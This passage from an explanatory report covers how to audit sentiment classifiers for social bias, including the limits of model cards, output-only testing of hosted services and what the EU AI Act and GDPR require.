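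A readable model can still be biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that the linear models were more biased than BERT in every language. That result doesn't refute Rudin, since nobody had inspected and corrected the linear models' weights. But corrections work only for words that somebody thinks to check. If a developer equalised the weights of country names but overlooked "Kabul", "Afghan" and "mosque", part of the bias would remain.

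Lower accuracy is the more serious difficulty. Rudin disputes that readable models must be less accurate, but her argument mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. In text, the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours, and the linear models were much less accurate than BERT. A classifier's errors also harm the people whose messages it misclassifies. A word-count model is therefore a reasonable choice where mistakes about identity words would be especially harmful and the language is simple, but it is not a general replacement for transformers.

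### Model cards as audit evidence

A model card is often the only documentation that outsiders can get. In the card for the film classifier, the company disclosed more than it had to by reporting a serious fault in a model it distributes. Such an admission is good evidence that the fault exists, but the card provides little evidence of its extent. It gives figures for only two countries and one sentence, with no average gap, no results for other sentences and no accuracy for texts that mention particular countries.

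A model card that doesn't mention bias is even weaker evidence of how the model behaves. The model had been public for about 27 months before Hugging Face added the bias warning. If the weights stayed the same, a user who concluded from the earlier card that the model was unbiased would have been wrong.

The card also leaves much of the testing to users, advising them to probe the model thoroughly for their own purposes and to start with the datasets WinoBias, Winogender and StereoSet. None of these is a sentiment test. WinoBias and Winogender examine whether a model uses gender stereotypes to decide which person a pronoun refers to, so a user would have to adapt their sentences to test a sentiment classifier. StereoSet also contains many of the flawed tests that Blodgett and colleagues found.

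Casper and colleagues regard a model card as much less informative than full records of training and testing. An auditor can best use a model card as a list of claims to verify. The claim about France and Afghanistan takes a minute to check, and an investigation of the cause could begin with the training data named in the card.

### Hosted and commercial services

Companies that sell sentiment analysis usually run the model on their own servers, so a customer can test only the outputs. Even a few test sentences can reveal a problem. In October 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that Google's commercial service gave negative scores to sentences such as "I'm a homosexual", and Google apologised. But the journalist's few sentences couldn't establish how often the problem affected customers' texts, and an outsider couldn't tell what caused it.

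A commercial service may also consist of several components. If it translates a Polish message into English before scoring it, a difference in scores between two names could come from the translation or the classifier. An auditor who sees only the final score can't test them separately.

Sometimes an auditor can identify the model behind a service. Datasaur states that its sentiment feature uses the DistilBERT classifier. If a service returned probabilities, an auditor could send it several hundred sentences and compare the probabilities with those from the public model. A match to four decimal places on every sentence would be strong evidence that the weights are the same. The auditor could then examine the public copy in full.

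A hosted model can change without notice while its name stays the same, so an audit carried out in June applies only to the version that ran in June. Auditors can detect many changes by saving the scores for a fixed set of sentences and rescoring them regularly. With a fine-tuned classifier, a difference larger than rounding error suggests that something has changed. Prompted models vary from run to run, so auditors have to compare how often the model gives each label. If it called a sentence negative in 8 of 100 runs in June and 20 of 100 in July, chance alone would rarely explain the difference. Unchanged scores on the saved sentences don't prove that scores for other sentences are unchanged, though a larger and more varied set gives stronger evidence that they are.

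Unlike an outside auditor, a customer with a large archive of messages can sample the texts it actually sends to the service, so its results apply directly to its own use. The customer can also insist on a contract that requires the provider to announce new versions and allow time to repeat the audit.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk and imposes transparency duties on those who use them. But it defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban therefore doesn't cover sentiment analysis of written text, though it does cover systems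 that infer emotions from the way someone types.

The exclusion of text depends on the European Commission's interpretation of the ban. The ban's wording mentions only inferring emotions, and the Commission adds the condition that the inference use biometric data, to keep the ban consistent with the Act's other rules. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also treats text as excluded, but finds it unclear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. Such a tool would presumably count as text analysis if it scored only the words in the transcript, but it would process biometric data if it also used the speaker's tone of voice.

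A text classifier can still be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas, including employment and access to credit. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft guidelines, explains that an employment tool can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision, if that person relies significantly on its output. A company that used the sentiment of customers' comments to decide which employees to promote could therefore fall under the rules. According to the draft, a bank that used the same classifier to handle complaints about loan decisions would not be assessing creditworthiness. The draft also treats a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider's documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, which could affect language models prompted to classify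 sentiment.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change its definition of emotion recognition. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the substance of Annex III is also unchanged. The main change for audits is a delay in the duty of providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias. For Annex III uses, this duty now starts on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make the systems they use comply by August 2030.

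Technical standards are also late. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published.

The amended Act makes some bias tests easier to carry out lawfully. Comparing error rates between groups of writers can require data on their ethnicity or religion, which EU law strictly protects. The new Article 4a allows developers and users of any AI system to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, subject to safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. The article creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk, so the AI Act doesn't generally require anyone to test an ordinary text sentiment classifier for social bias.

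The EU's AI Office can now order the operators it supervises to give access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent auditors. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, describes these powers as directed at providers of general-purpose models, so they would probably not apply to a small firm that fine-tuned its own DistilBERT.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by decisions based on most Annex III systems a separate right to an explanation. agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the organisation using the system must provide it, even if a person took part in the decision. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

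Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. An employer might satisfy it by stating that customer sentiment made up a third of an employee's rating. The employee would still not know why one comment scored 0.08, so the employer could meet the duty while the classifier remained opaque.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers decisions made entirely by automated means. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough. The GDPR also applies when no biometric data is involved. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the law by analysing emotions in recorded calls, which the Future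 of Privacy Forum notes it treated as ordinary personal data. Customers' emails are personal data too, so a regulator could apply similar reasoning to a company that scores emails for sentiment.
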